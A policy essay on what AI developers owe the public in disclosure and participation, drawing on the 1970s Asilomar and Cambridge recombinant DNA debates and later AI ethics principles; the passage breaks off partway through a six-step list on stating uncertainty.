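# Disclosure and Public Participation in AI Development: What Researchers Owe Society and How to Meet It

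## The two duties and where they came from

People who develop a powerful technology may owe society two things, which debates about AI often treat as one. The first is disclosure, which means telling people outside a project what it has found, what the technology can do, what went wrong or what nobody yet knows. The second is public participation, which means any arrangement that lets people who are neither developers nor officials influence a decision about the technology.

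Both duties are older than AI. Between 1974 and 1977, molecular biologists and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The dispute is still a standard reference point in science policy. It is also a convenient test case because the scientists took on the duty of disclosure but not that of public participation, which the city then had to provide for itself.

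### The scientists' admission

In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, biologists learned that colleagues could now splice together DNA from different sources. Two attendees pressed for a discussion of the dangers, and the participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague telephoned to object.

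Berg's committee published its answer in *Science* in July 1974 as a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee explained that researchers copied the new molecules inside *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. New DNA might therefore spread widely, with unpredictable effects. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It also requested an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

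The letter is a good example of disclosure. Its signatories, several of whom did this research themselves, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", that hardly any data existed, and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, which was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

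The international meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg settled the guest list, and about 150 scientists came from the United States and 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the meeting was over. A few lawyers warned that the public, which paid for the research, would want a say in it. On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, who argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work alone and that the pause should last until the public had a way to participate. Fredrickson records no formal discussion of the letter. On the final morning Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement that the organisers had spent the night writing. Four or five people voted against it, and one of them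 protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The final text, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, urged caution because too little was known about the risks. It allowed most work to resume, provided that containment matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to air locks and showers, and added a biological barrier in the form of host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Precautions were to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge grew. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, had to wait. The organisers said they knew little about whether laboratory strains survive in the outside world, and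 nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect higher organisms. They conceded that molecular biologists did not usually do the research that would settle these questions.

The disclosure was candid and specific, but its audience was narrow. The Academy's president remarked that the organisers had written "only to the cognoscenti in the field". Principal investigators had to explain the hazards to their laboratory staff before work began, but nobody had to explain them to the neighbours or ask for their views.

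### The Cambridge review board

Harvard's neighbours learned by accident that the university wanted to build a laboratory at containment level P3, the second strictest of the four in the NIH scheme. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the public meeting required for the building permit, which Harvard announced in a local newspaper's classified advertisements in February 1976. The announcement described a plan to "renovate" laboratory space without explicitly mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory on safety grounds, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. In June a weekly newspaper ran the story on its cover, and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it.

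Vellucci called hearings, which drew overflow crowds. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, but the group's account is more specific. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on what should follow.

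City manager James Sullivan picked the members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council that August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he thought it would split into camps that competed for the neutrals. He also rejected a board of biologists. The issue had reached the city because biologists disagreed about the hazard, so he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view, and he saw a problem with letting scientists who had an interest in the experiments control them. He instead approached residents from different backgrounds and different parts of the city.

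The people he named included:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
- a former councillor who had chaired the council's health committee
- a structural engineer
- a physician with a certificate in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee

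Scheffler also lists Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sympathised with Science for the People, so the board was not quite as free of prior views as Sullivan hoped. By the time it reported, it had eight members and Hayes chaired it. Cambridge Day notes that none of them had done biological research. They were "lay" with respect to molecular biology, but several knew a good deal about medicine or public health.

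Sullivan asked the board to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants with his approval, request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ask for laboratory designs and take questions from residents. The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. They asked for proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", which no research could provide if the phrase were taken literally. In practice, they looked for conditions under which they could accept the risk.

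The board concluded that P3 research could go ahead under stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists with views as different as George Wald's and Matthew Meselson's praised the decision. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes how Vellucci tried once more to ban the research outright on 7 February 1977, lost, and then voted with everyone else to adopt the board's proposals.

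The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the advice into law. Laboratories had to:

- write a safety manual and train everyone who worked there
- use weakened host organisms for all P3 work
- test the organisms that they made for resistance to common antibiotics
- try to detect whether those organisms had colonised laboratory workers
- report unusual illnesses among those workers to the city

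Each institution's biohazard committee had to include at least one community representative with no tie to the institution. A new city committee would review proposals and inspect sites. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The city also banned the most hazardous class of experiments.

Public participation did little to change the main decision. The scientists at Asilomar and the residents of Cambridge both concluded that the work should continue inside suitable containment. But the board changed the conditions, gave them legal force and enabled outsiders to check compliance. Its members also believed that, because they were independent, they had deliberated without fear that universities would lose money or staff if the answer was no.

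The arrangement hindered some researchers. David Baltimore, one of the signatories of the 1974 letter, complained to MIT that Cambridge forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space while they waited for their own laboratory. Still, the rules did not drive the field away. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had recombinant DNA regulations, and Scheffler calls the area the world's densest cluster of the biotechnology industry. When Biogen chose a site in 1980, its finance chief favoured Cambridge partly because the dispute over the rules there was settled, while neighbouring cities were still an unknown. Nearness to Harvard and MIT also mattered a great deal, so the regulations don't fully explain Cambridge's appeal.

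None of the feared hazards had appeared by 1991, when Fredrickson wrote. He argued that Asilomar should not be judged by that outcome, because nobody could have known it in 1975. The board, too, should be judged by what its members could have known at the time.

### Why the first duty does not cover the second

Berg's group disclosed about as much as anyone could ask. Its members published their worry before any harm had occurred, stated how weak their evidence was and stopped their own work. Yet residents of Cambridge had no more influence over Harvard's laboratory than before. Disclosure gives people information, but no amount of it gives them the share in a decision that participation does.

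However, disclosure can create the demand for participation. In 1981 an alderman in neighbouring Somerville asked the scientists behind another biotechnology company how his constituents should feel about work that had frightened people of the scientists' own background a few years earlier. The question was fair, because experts who say they cannot assess a hazard are telling everyone else that expertise alone won't settle the matter.

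Harvard's classified advertisement is the opposite case. Residents could attend the meeting, so they formally had a chance to take part, but almost nobody knew there was anything to discuss. Participation depends on disclosure, whereas people can be informed about a decision without having a say in it.

A defender of Asilomar could argue, with some justification, that the conference had the technical job of matching types of experiment to types of containment, and that a nun and a structural engineer had little to add to that. The Cambridge board did not try to redo the classification. It accepted the NIH guidelines as a minimum, and asked whether they were enough for a densely populated city and who would make sure that laboratories followed them. Those questions are partly about who should bear a risk, and biologists have no special authority on that. The organisers of Asilomar had also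 conceded that early estimates of the risk would be intuitive.

The contrast has since become something of a legend. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of how people recorded and remembered the dispute, associates Asilomar with self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and Cambridge with participation and transparency, but warns that the Cambridge story is partly myth. The warning is sensible, because the Asilomar scientists were open about the hazard and an official handpicked the Cambridge board. The board also declined to address the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which were outside its charge.

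### Responsible research and innovation

Cambridge improvised its process after a newspaper story. Responsible research and innovation is a research-policy approach meant to make something similar routine. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it its best-known form in 2013, with four dimensions: anticipation of effects, reflexivity (scientists examining their own assumptions), inclusion of wider publics, and responsiveness (changing course as a result). All three helped the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, turn the idea into guidance for researchers, known as AREA: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

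| Dimension (2013) | EPSRC's verb | What researchers should do | Nearest match in the recombinant DNA case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Anticipate | Explore possible effects, intended or not, without trying to predict | The 1974 scenario of altered gut bacteria spreading |
| Reflexivity | Reflect | Examine purposes, assumptions and areas of ignorance | Asilomar's list of unknowns, which dealt with safety and left purposes alone |
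| Inclusion | Engage | Open these questions to wider debate | The Cambridge hearings and review board |
| Responsiveness | Act | Use the results to steer the research | The pause, and the city's extra conditions |

This scheme lists participation separately but does not list disclosure. A research group could anticipate and reflect conscientiously in private, and outsiders would learn of it only at the third step. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, identify this gap and argue that reflexivity has to be a public practice, not just private reflection.

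Their deeper complaint is that public exercises often stay at the margins while funders and firms make the key commitments earlier and elsewhere. The public then discusses how to carry out a plan when it should be discussing which plan to choose. They also find little in the literature about power or about who answers to whom. The Cambridge board largely fits the complaint about limited discussion, since it could ask only about public health in one city, but it was not marginal, because a council with legal powers stood behind it.

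EPSRC expects researchers to follow the approach and to report concerns to it, but does not prescribe how. It accepts that in some fields detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted. Its leverage over researchers comes from the grants it awards.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Deciding when disclosure and public participation should happen is difficult because of a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 1980, David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology, observed that a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

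Technologies are hard to control late partly because people have already built things and spent money. There is also a political reason, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains: constituencies with an interest in keeping a technology going form around it. Vellucci, for example, wanted a total ban in 1977. One biotechnology executive recalled that in 1982 Vellucci privately told him he would roast him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge for the jobs and tax revenue. When Biogen applied to expand that year, no residents came to object.

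Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, choose many small units over a few very large ones, and make reversible decisions. Asilomar's enfeebled bacteria were a remedy of this kind, because an escape would matter less if the escaped organism died. So was the Cambridge ordinance, which the council passed before the industry arrived and rewrote in 1981, when companies wanted to grow bacteria in far larger volumes. Early rules can be useful even when they rest on poor knowledge, as long as someone can revise them.

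### What is different about frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several things that helped in the 1970s are missing here.

Funding is the clearest difference between AI and these earlier cases. The NIH could quickly turn Asilomar's statement into rules because it paid for the laboratories, and EPSRC's framework also depends on its power as a funder. Frontier AI developers rely largely on private capital, so a research council has no grant to withhold from them. Privately funded companies are not necessarily hostile to rules, as Biogen's choice of Cambridge suggests, but someone other than the funder has to make the rules.

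The generality of AI models is a harder problem. Berg's committee could name two types of experiment to defer, and Cambridge could identify one building and the people who lived around it. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions for users in many countries, so it is harder to anticipate its effects and to say which public ought to take part. A town can refuse permission for a data centre, but most of the people the model affects will live elsewhere.

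A similar process might also be too slow for AI. The pause lasted seven months and the Cambridge board sat for four. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a process that long could easily end after the developer has replaced the model under review.

Finally, developers use models internally for programming and AI research before the public knows the models exist. A public process that begins with a product launch misses the decisions about this internal use. Internal use also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, since a technology can start to become entrenched before outsiders know there is something to control.

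A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers now use system cards as a main way to disclose information, including what they do not know. What they do not know can be a matter of risk (known outcomes and known odds), uncertainty (unknown odds), ambiguity (disagreement about what the outcomes are or which of them matter) or ignorance (outcomes that nobody has thought of).

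Full disclosure is sometimes unwise because true information, such as working instructions for an attack, can create risks when it spreads. These risks are called information hazards. One response is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness first tells those who can repair it, then tells the public on an agreed timetable. Another is restricted access, which lets only vetted people or organisations use a model or see a finding. In a security-sensitive project, some details could help attackers or rival states, which limits who may know about the research or take part in it.

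A citizens' assembly is a form of public participation in which ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The Cambridge board worked the same way, except that its members were not chosen by lottery.

Secrecy, too, can be shallow, when outsiders know that someone is withholding something, or deep, when they do not know there is anything to ask about. The press embargo at Asilomar was shallow, since sixteen reporters sat in the room and published when it lifted. Harvard's advertisement was closer to deep, because a resident who read in February 1976 that the university planned to renovate some laboratories had no reason to ask about recombinant DNA.

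## What the proposed norms ask, and the case for and against them

Four documents published between 2017 and 2025 set out what AI researchers and developers owe the public. None has legal force. All four call for some kind of disclosure, but only two clearly call for ordinary people to take part in decisions, and those two rely on governments to arrange most of that participation.

The oldest is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute, a think tank that works on AI risk, drew up the principles at the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975. Like Berg's meeting, this one was invite-only, according to the institute. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers surveyed the guests, who came from academia and industry, revised the draft with them, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.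 Such a high threshold tends to exclude anything contentious, which may be why most of the principles are so general.

The Université de Montréal started a more open process in November 2017 with a preliminary declaration built on seven values. According to *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, a summary of the process, more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders then took part in 15 workshops over three months. The final *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has ten principles, so the text changed during the process. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher who helped write it, told Canada's parliament that it is not binding but is meant to guide standards and legislation (openparliament.ca).

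The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. The *Recommendation* asks their governments to apply its provisions voluntarily, by passing laws where necessary. It also offers guidance to everyone else involved with AI, from researchers to end users.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) is the newest of the four and has the narrowest subject. It proposes rules for organisations whose work might produce a conscious AI system, including developers who do not intend to build one.

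| Norm | Disclosure | Participation | Whom it binds | Exception for danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Transparency among researchers and developers; exchange with policy-makers; ability to find out why a system caused harm | None, though control of advanced AI should not subvert civic processes | Nobody; supporters sign it | None that covers withholding findings |
| Montréal Declaration | Report errors, unexpected effects and security breaches to authorities, stakeholders and the people affected; keep research open to all | Citizens should be able to deliberate on the aims and limits of public AI systems that significantly affect them | Nobody; it addresses anyone who wants to develop AI responsibly, and political representatives | Restrict access to an algorithm if its misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable |
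| UNESCO | Transparency suited to context and impact, including public-interest information that companies hold | Stakeholders at every stage; citizens in ethical impact assessments | Member states, voluntarily | Balance transparency against privacy, safety and security |
| Butlin and Lappas | Share knowledge with the public, researchers and authorities; admit uncertainty | Consult outside experts, and perhaps the public on momentous decisions | Organisations that choose to adopt the principles | Withhold what would help irresponsible actors build conscious systems that might suffer or cause harm |

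Like the 1975 conference, the Asilomar AI Principles leave out the public. They intend transparency for other researchers and developers, then for policy-makers, and no clause obliges anyone to tell the public anything. The Future of Life Institute, which published the principles, has since moved towards public participation. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a proposed ban.

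The Montréal Declaration is the most demanding of the four, but it has gaps. Its clause on deliberation covers "public" AI systems, which probably means those used by public authorities, since a neighbouring clause deals with algorithms they use. A chatbot that a private company sells to millions of people would then fall outside it. The exception for danger treats restriction as prudent only when misuse is both dangerous and highly probable, so on a literal reading a small chance of catastrophic misuse would not qualify. Another clause says AI research should "remain open and accessible to all", with no exception. The declaration's reading guide says that each principle limits the others, so a researcher with a dangerous finding has to work out where the boundary lies.

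UNESCO's text goes further than the rest in treating refusal as a legitimate outcome, because it offers societies a basis to "accept or reject AI technologies". But it calls for impact assessments to be open to the public only "where appropriate", and it does not specify who decides that.

The same imbalance appears in a more recent set of norms for a more dangerous field, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) drew on a meeting of more than 100 experts, again at Asilomar. They want developers to assess weapons-relevant capabilities before release, and they want safeguards against disclosing sensitive nuclear and biological information. They also call for "globally inclusive" governance, by which they mean cooperation and shared benefits between countries, but they propose no role for laypeople.

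### The Butlin and Lappas principles

If an AI system were conscious, meaning that it had experiences of its own, it might be able to suffer, and people might owe it moral consideration. Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to think any AI system was conscious when they wrote. But they argued that developers might build a conscious system soon, because several neuroscientific theories tie consciousness to processes that a computer could carry out. Other experts think consciousness depends on biological details that computers lack.

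The first principle is that organisations should study AI consciousness to prevent mistreatment and to understand its risks and benefits. The second is that they should try to build a conscious system only if doing so would contribute significantly to those aims and they can minimise suffering. The third is that they should proceed gradually, with transparent safety protocols and advice from outside experts on whether to continue.

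The fourth and fifth principles are about disclosure. Organisations should share what they learn so that other researchers can check it and authorities can use it. But a team that believed it had built a conscious system should generally show the full technical details only to vetted experts and authorities. Publishing them would be an unusual information hazard because it could harm the system itself, which other people could copy and mistreat.

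The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had gone further in 2021 and called for a global moratorium on this research. Butlin and Lappas disagree, mainly because they think well-aimed research can reduce the risk of large-scale suffering, for instance by showing developers how to build useful systems that are not conscious. They add that developers who avoid the subject could still create conscious systems by accident. They point to Perceiver, a neural network design that turned out to contain elements of a "global workspace", a structure that one leading theory associates with consciousness. Its designers had not set out to build one. The example does not show that Perceiver was conscious.

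Under the principle on communication, a company misleads people if it promises to "solve consciousness" or if it makes its chatbot insist that an AI could not possibly be conscious. It is useful to check disclosures in general for both faults, since a confident denial can hide as much uncertainty as a confident boast.

Butlin and Lappas say much less about participation. They suggest in passing that organisations "might" engage the public on some momentous decisions, but their principle mentions only experts. They worry that public debate could polarise between people who are sure that chatbots have feelings and people who find the idea absurd, and that confused views could take decades to clear up. They propose informing the debate well from the start, which supports more disclosure but does not obviously justify leaving the public out.

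The public does seem to value expertise on AI consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Both groups thought expertise from several disciplines would be important for identifying subjective experience in AI, and both wanted developers to put safeguards in place now. But people who want experts to identify conscious systems may not want them to decide what to do next.

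Conscium, a London company where Lappas works, funded Butlin's contribution. Butlin and Lappas disclosed this, and their principles would restrain companies in this field more than make them look good, but rejecting a moratorium does suit an organisation with an interest in the research.

### Judging which mistake is worse

One argument for these obligations comes from the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

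The same reasoning applies to a developer who has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *D*, release makes sense whenever *p* is below 10%. If *H* is 99 times *D*, the limit falls to 1%. Two people who agree that *p* is 5% can therefore disagree about release because they differ on how much each mistake matters, and testing the model won't settle that disagreement.

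Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let someone else decide what to do. Applied to AI, this would mean that the developer publishes the probability and a government chooses the limit, which is an attractive division of labour. Rudner had anticipated the objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. I think this answer is a little hasty, since researchers can also report how uncertain their estimate is.

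Heather Douglas's version is harder to rebut because, as she argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), researchers make such judgements long before they reach a final probability. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as malignant risks a false alarm, and counting them as benign risks missing a real hazard. People who test AI models have to make similar choices, such as how many attempts a model gets at a dangerous task or whether a half-correct answer counts as success. Douglas thought that values can help researchers decide how much evidence is enough but cannot take the place of evidence.

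This is a strong argument for disclosure. When a developer calls a model safe, outsiders cannot assess the claim unless they know what limit the developer used and which mistake it tried harder to avoid. The argument for participation is weaker, because it shows that somebody has to make a value judgement but not who should make it. The preamble to the Montréal Declaration assigns that judgement to citizens, who are to determine the moral and political ends that "give meaning to the risks", but giving citizens this role requires a separate argument.

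### The claim of people who bear the risk

The usual argument is that people who expose others to a risk owe them a hearing. A hearing obliges the decision-maker to consider objections and give reasons. This is a weaker requirement than consent, which would give every affected person a veto and make it impossible to build even a road. The argument is strongest when the people who bear the risk do not profit from it, as when Harvard wanted a laboratory in a crowded city.

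Defenders of representative government answer that citizens already have a say, because they elect the governments that can regulate AI and can vote out those that do it badly. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that once voters have elected someone, political action is that person's business and not theirs. On this view, a citizens' panel just adds a second set of representatives, whom nobody elected and nobody can vote out.

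This is a good objection where an elected government has considered the question. If a legislature has debated and passed a rule, a panel should advise and not overrule. But often no legislature has made the decision. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, point out that "a few people at very few companies" are choosing whether to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. Elections also exclude people in other countries, so a person in Kenya who bears a risk from an American model cannot vote for the government that could regulate its developer.

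Governments may also not listen well between elections. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes doubts about whether officials are able or willing to consider the results of public participation properly. This suggests that representation leaves something out, but also that a panel may not fix it.

A related objection is that researchers have no mandate to choose who represents the public. A laboratory that picks forty people to consult has decided whose interests count, and it may pick people who are likely to agree with it. Lazar and Pascal, on the other side of the debate, similarly argue that a company that invites "democratic inputs" still controls the agenda and decides where the inputs are welcome.

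I think the objection holds against developers that choose who represents the public, but not against participation in general. In Cambridge, the city manager chose the review board, and Harvard and MIT had to answer its questions. Researchers in that position have a more modest duty to supply the information, turn up and respond to what they hear.

### What outsiders know

Participation may also improve the decision. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) describes a well-known example from the hills of Cumbria in northern England, where fallout from Chernobyl contaminated sheep in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination to pass within weeks because they had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants could still take up the caesium, and restrictions on selling sheep lasted for years. Local farmers knew a great deal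 about grazing on those hills and could see practical flaws in some of the scientists' experiments, but the scientists made little use of their knowledge.

UNESCO applies the same idea to medicine. It wants teams that develop medical algorithms to include patients, caregivers or other users as "domain experts".

The opposing view is that laypeople do not know enough to help and may do harm. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes political decisions that others make incompetently. Brennan writes about voters, but the argument also applies to AI panels. If people with mistaken ideas about AI influence how developers release it, they impose a risk on everyone else.

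How much lay ignorance matters depends on the question. The Cumbrian farmers did not understand caesium chemistry better than the chemists. Similarly, a teacher can report what a chatbot has done to homework but probably can't tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. For such narrow technical questions, Brennan's worry seems right to me, and a panel of laypeople should not decide them. For questions about how people live and work, the developer may be the one who knows less. And when the question is which mistake would be worse, technical knowledge helps people understand the options but doesn't determine which is worse. Laypeople who start out ignorant can also learn, as the Cambridge board did when it spent four months studying the science before recommending anything.

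### Checking power, and the cost of delay

The last argument is that people with a lot of power make mistakes and favour their own interests, so someone independent should be able to see what they are doing and stop them. This applies whether or not outsiders are wise. Lazar and Pascal think that companies cannot provide this check themselves, even with unusual governance arrangements, because a board of directors cannot represent all the people whose lives AGI would change. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, financial interests will determine its priorities. Their example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

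They therefore want more than safety rules. They want the public to decide first whether it wants AGI at all and, if it does, a publicly funded effort alongside the private ones. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can reject a technology. Cloning is some evidence of this, but few companies stood to make money from cloning people, whereas the commercial pressure to build AI is enormous.

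The argument from power supports disclosure more directly than public participation. A regulator, court or independent auditor could also check a developer, and might do so better than a panel of residents. But none of them can check a company whose activities they don't know about.

Opponents reply that checks take time and that the delay could cause deaths. If AI leads to better treatments, some of the people who die during a year's delay would otherwise have lived. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, made an extreme version of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he described deaths as a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was held back. Butlin and Lappas warn more mildly that misplaced concern for AI welfare could slow innovation and forfeit large benefits.

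These losses are real, and any honest comparison has to count them in *D*, the harm from withholding a safe model. A large *D* raises the level of risk worth accepting, but it doesn't show that the risk is below that level or that the developer should be the one to make the comparison. Patients waiting for a treatment have as good a claim to be heard as people who fear the technology, and a fair process would include them.

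A developer can publish what it doesn't know about a model on the day of release with little delay, so delay is a much stronger objection to a public process that has to finish before release. Promises that such a process will be short deserve some scepticism, because Cambridge's three-month moratorium lasted six months.

### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers on these questions suggests that they accept responsibility for the technology but rarely think of public participation as what is missing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, collected authors' names from 43,325 AI papers in an online preprint repository. The team invited 99,516 randomly selected authors to take part in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses.

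Two thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world impacts. The researchers had expected less agreement, since developers of earlier technologies often passed responsibility on to users. A majority also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, which is close to Lazar and Pascal's complaint.

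The survey also asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3,718 did so. The team sorted the answers into categories. Some of the results were:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Experts' own understanding of AI | 1.6% |
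| Lack of transparency about development or use | 0.6% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

The last figure amounts to only a handful of people. The other researchers may still support participation, because the question asked for a single greatest worry, and someone who strongly favours citizens' panels could still write "fake news". But roughly fifty times as many researchers worried mainly that the public doesn't understand AI as worried mainly that the public has no say in it. Researchers in universities, companies and the public sector were also about equally likely to agree that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks.

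Yet the public and the researchers largely agreed about what could go wrong. When O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public, both groups' top three harms were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The common view that the public's fears about AI are wilder than experts' doesn't fit well with this result, at least for this list of harms. The groups differed much more over benefits. About 36% of the public thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers.

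Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a very strong form of disclosure, even though their most common worry was malicious use. The survey did not define "open source", so respondents may have understood the term differently. Still, the two results show why norms on openness need a workable exception for dangerous cases.

The sample has serious limits. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analysed responses from only 4.3% of the people invited. People who care about responsibility were probably more likely to answer. The survey was in English, 81% of respondents were men, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so it is a poor guide to opinion inside frontier developers. The team also compared researchers worldwide with the British public, although it found no substantial differences when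 it checked its British respondents separately. The answers are more than two years old. I trust the large gaps between categories more than the exact percentages.

### Who bears the duties

"The people who create AI systems" could mean an engineer, a company or the investors behind it. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and each can truthfully say that someone else made the important decision. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A sensible response is to give each party the duties it has the power to carry out.

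Individual researchers have the least control over disclosure and public participation. They can be honest about uncertainty in their own papers, raise concerns with colleagues and refuse some kinds of work. They usually can't publish a company's test results or convene a citizens' assembly, so it makes little sense to blame them for not doing so. UNESCO asks governments to train AI researchers in research ethics and to require them to address ethical questions in their designs and publications. This roughly matches what individual researchers can do.

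Employers should carry most of the duty of disclosure, because they hold the information and decide when to release a model. Butlin and Lappas suggest ways for an organisation to make its promises harder to break. It can commit publicly, appoint non-executive directors to oversee the commitment, include responsible conduct in staff appraisals, and pay for audits by an outside body that also serves its competitors and so depends less on any one client. They admit that these measures may fail when the incentives to ignore them are strong.

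Funders can attach conditions to their money, as the NIH did after Asilomar. Butlin and Lappas would like private investors to do the same. Investors could, but they lose money when a release is late, so they are unlikely to enforce such conditions reliably without outside pressure.

The state is the only one of the four that can bind every developer in its territory, including those that never signed anything. It is also the natural organiser of public participation, because it can give the result legal force and has a better claim than any company to choose who takes part. Butlin and Lappas, who set out to write voluntary principles, conclude that legal intervention will probably become necessary.

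The state also affects what it is reasonable to ask of individuals. A researcher whose employer conceals a danger may have to choose between keeping quiet and losing a job. UNESCO lists whistle-blower protection among the accountability mechanisms it wants. Without that protection, a personal duty to disclose would often demand more than most people could reasonably bear.

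## Stating what is not known about consequences

A developer that accepts the duty of disclosure has to say what it doesn't know. To make this useful to readers, the developer should specify which claim is in doubt, how much doubt there is and what would reduce it. Saying only that "more research is needed" is not enough, because that is true of every technology.

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and wants to assure people that it won't recommend an overdose. The company could write its statement in six steps:

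1. **Name the claim.** Nobody can check "the chatbot is safe". People can check "the chatbot does not recommend more than the maximum daily dose".
2. **Give the evidence.** This includes the number of tests, who ran them and what they counted as a failure.
3. **State the conditions.** Perhaps the testers asked single questions in English, about adults, using one version of the model.
4. **List what nobody tested.** Long conversations and questions about children might belong here. It helps to separate tests that the company skipped from tests that nobody knows how to run.
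5. **Say who disagrees, and why.** A pharmacist on the team may think that the maximum dose is the wrong limit for patients with kidney disease.
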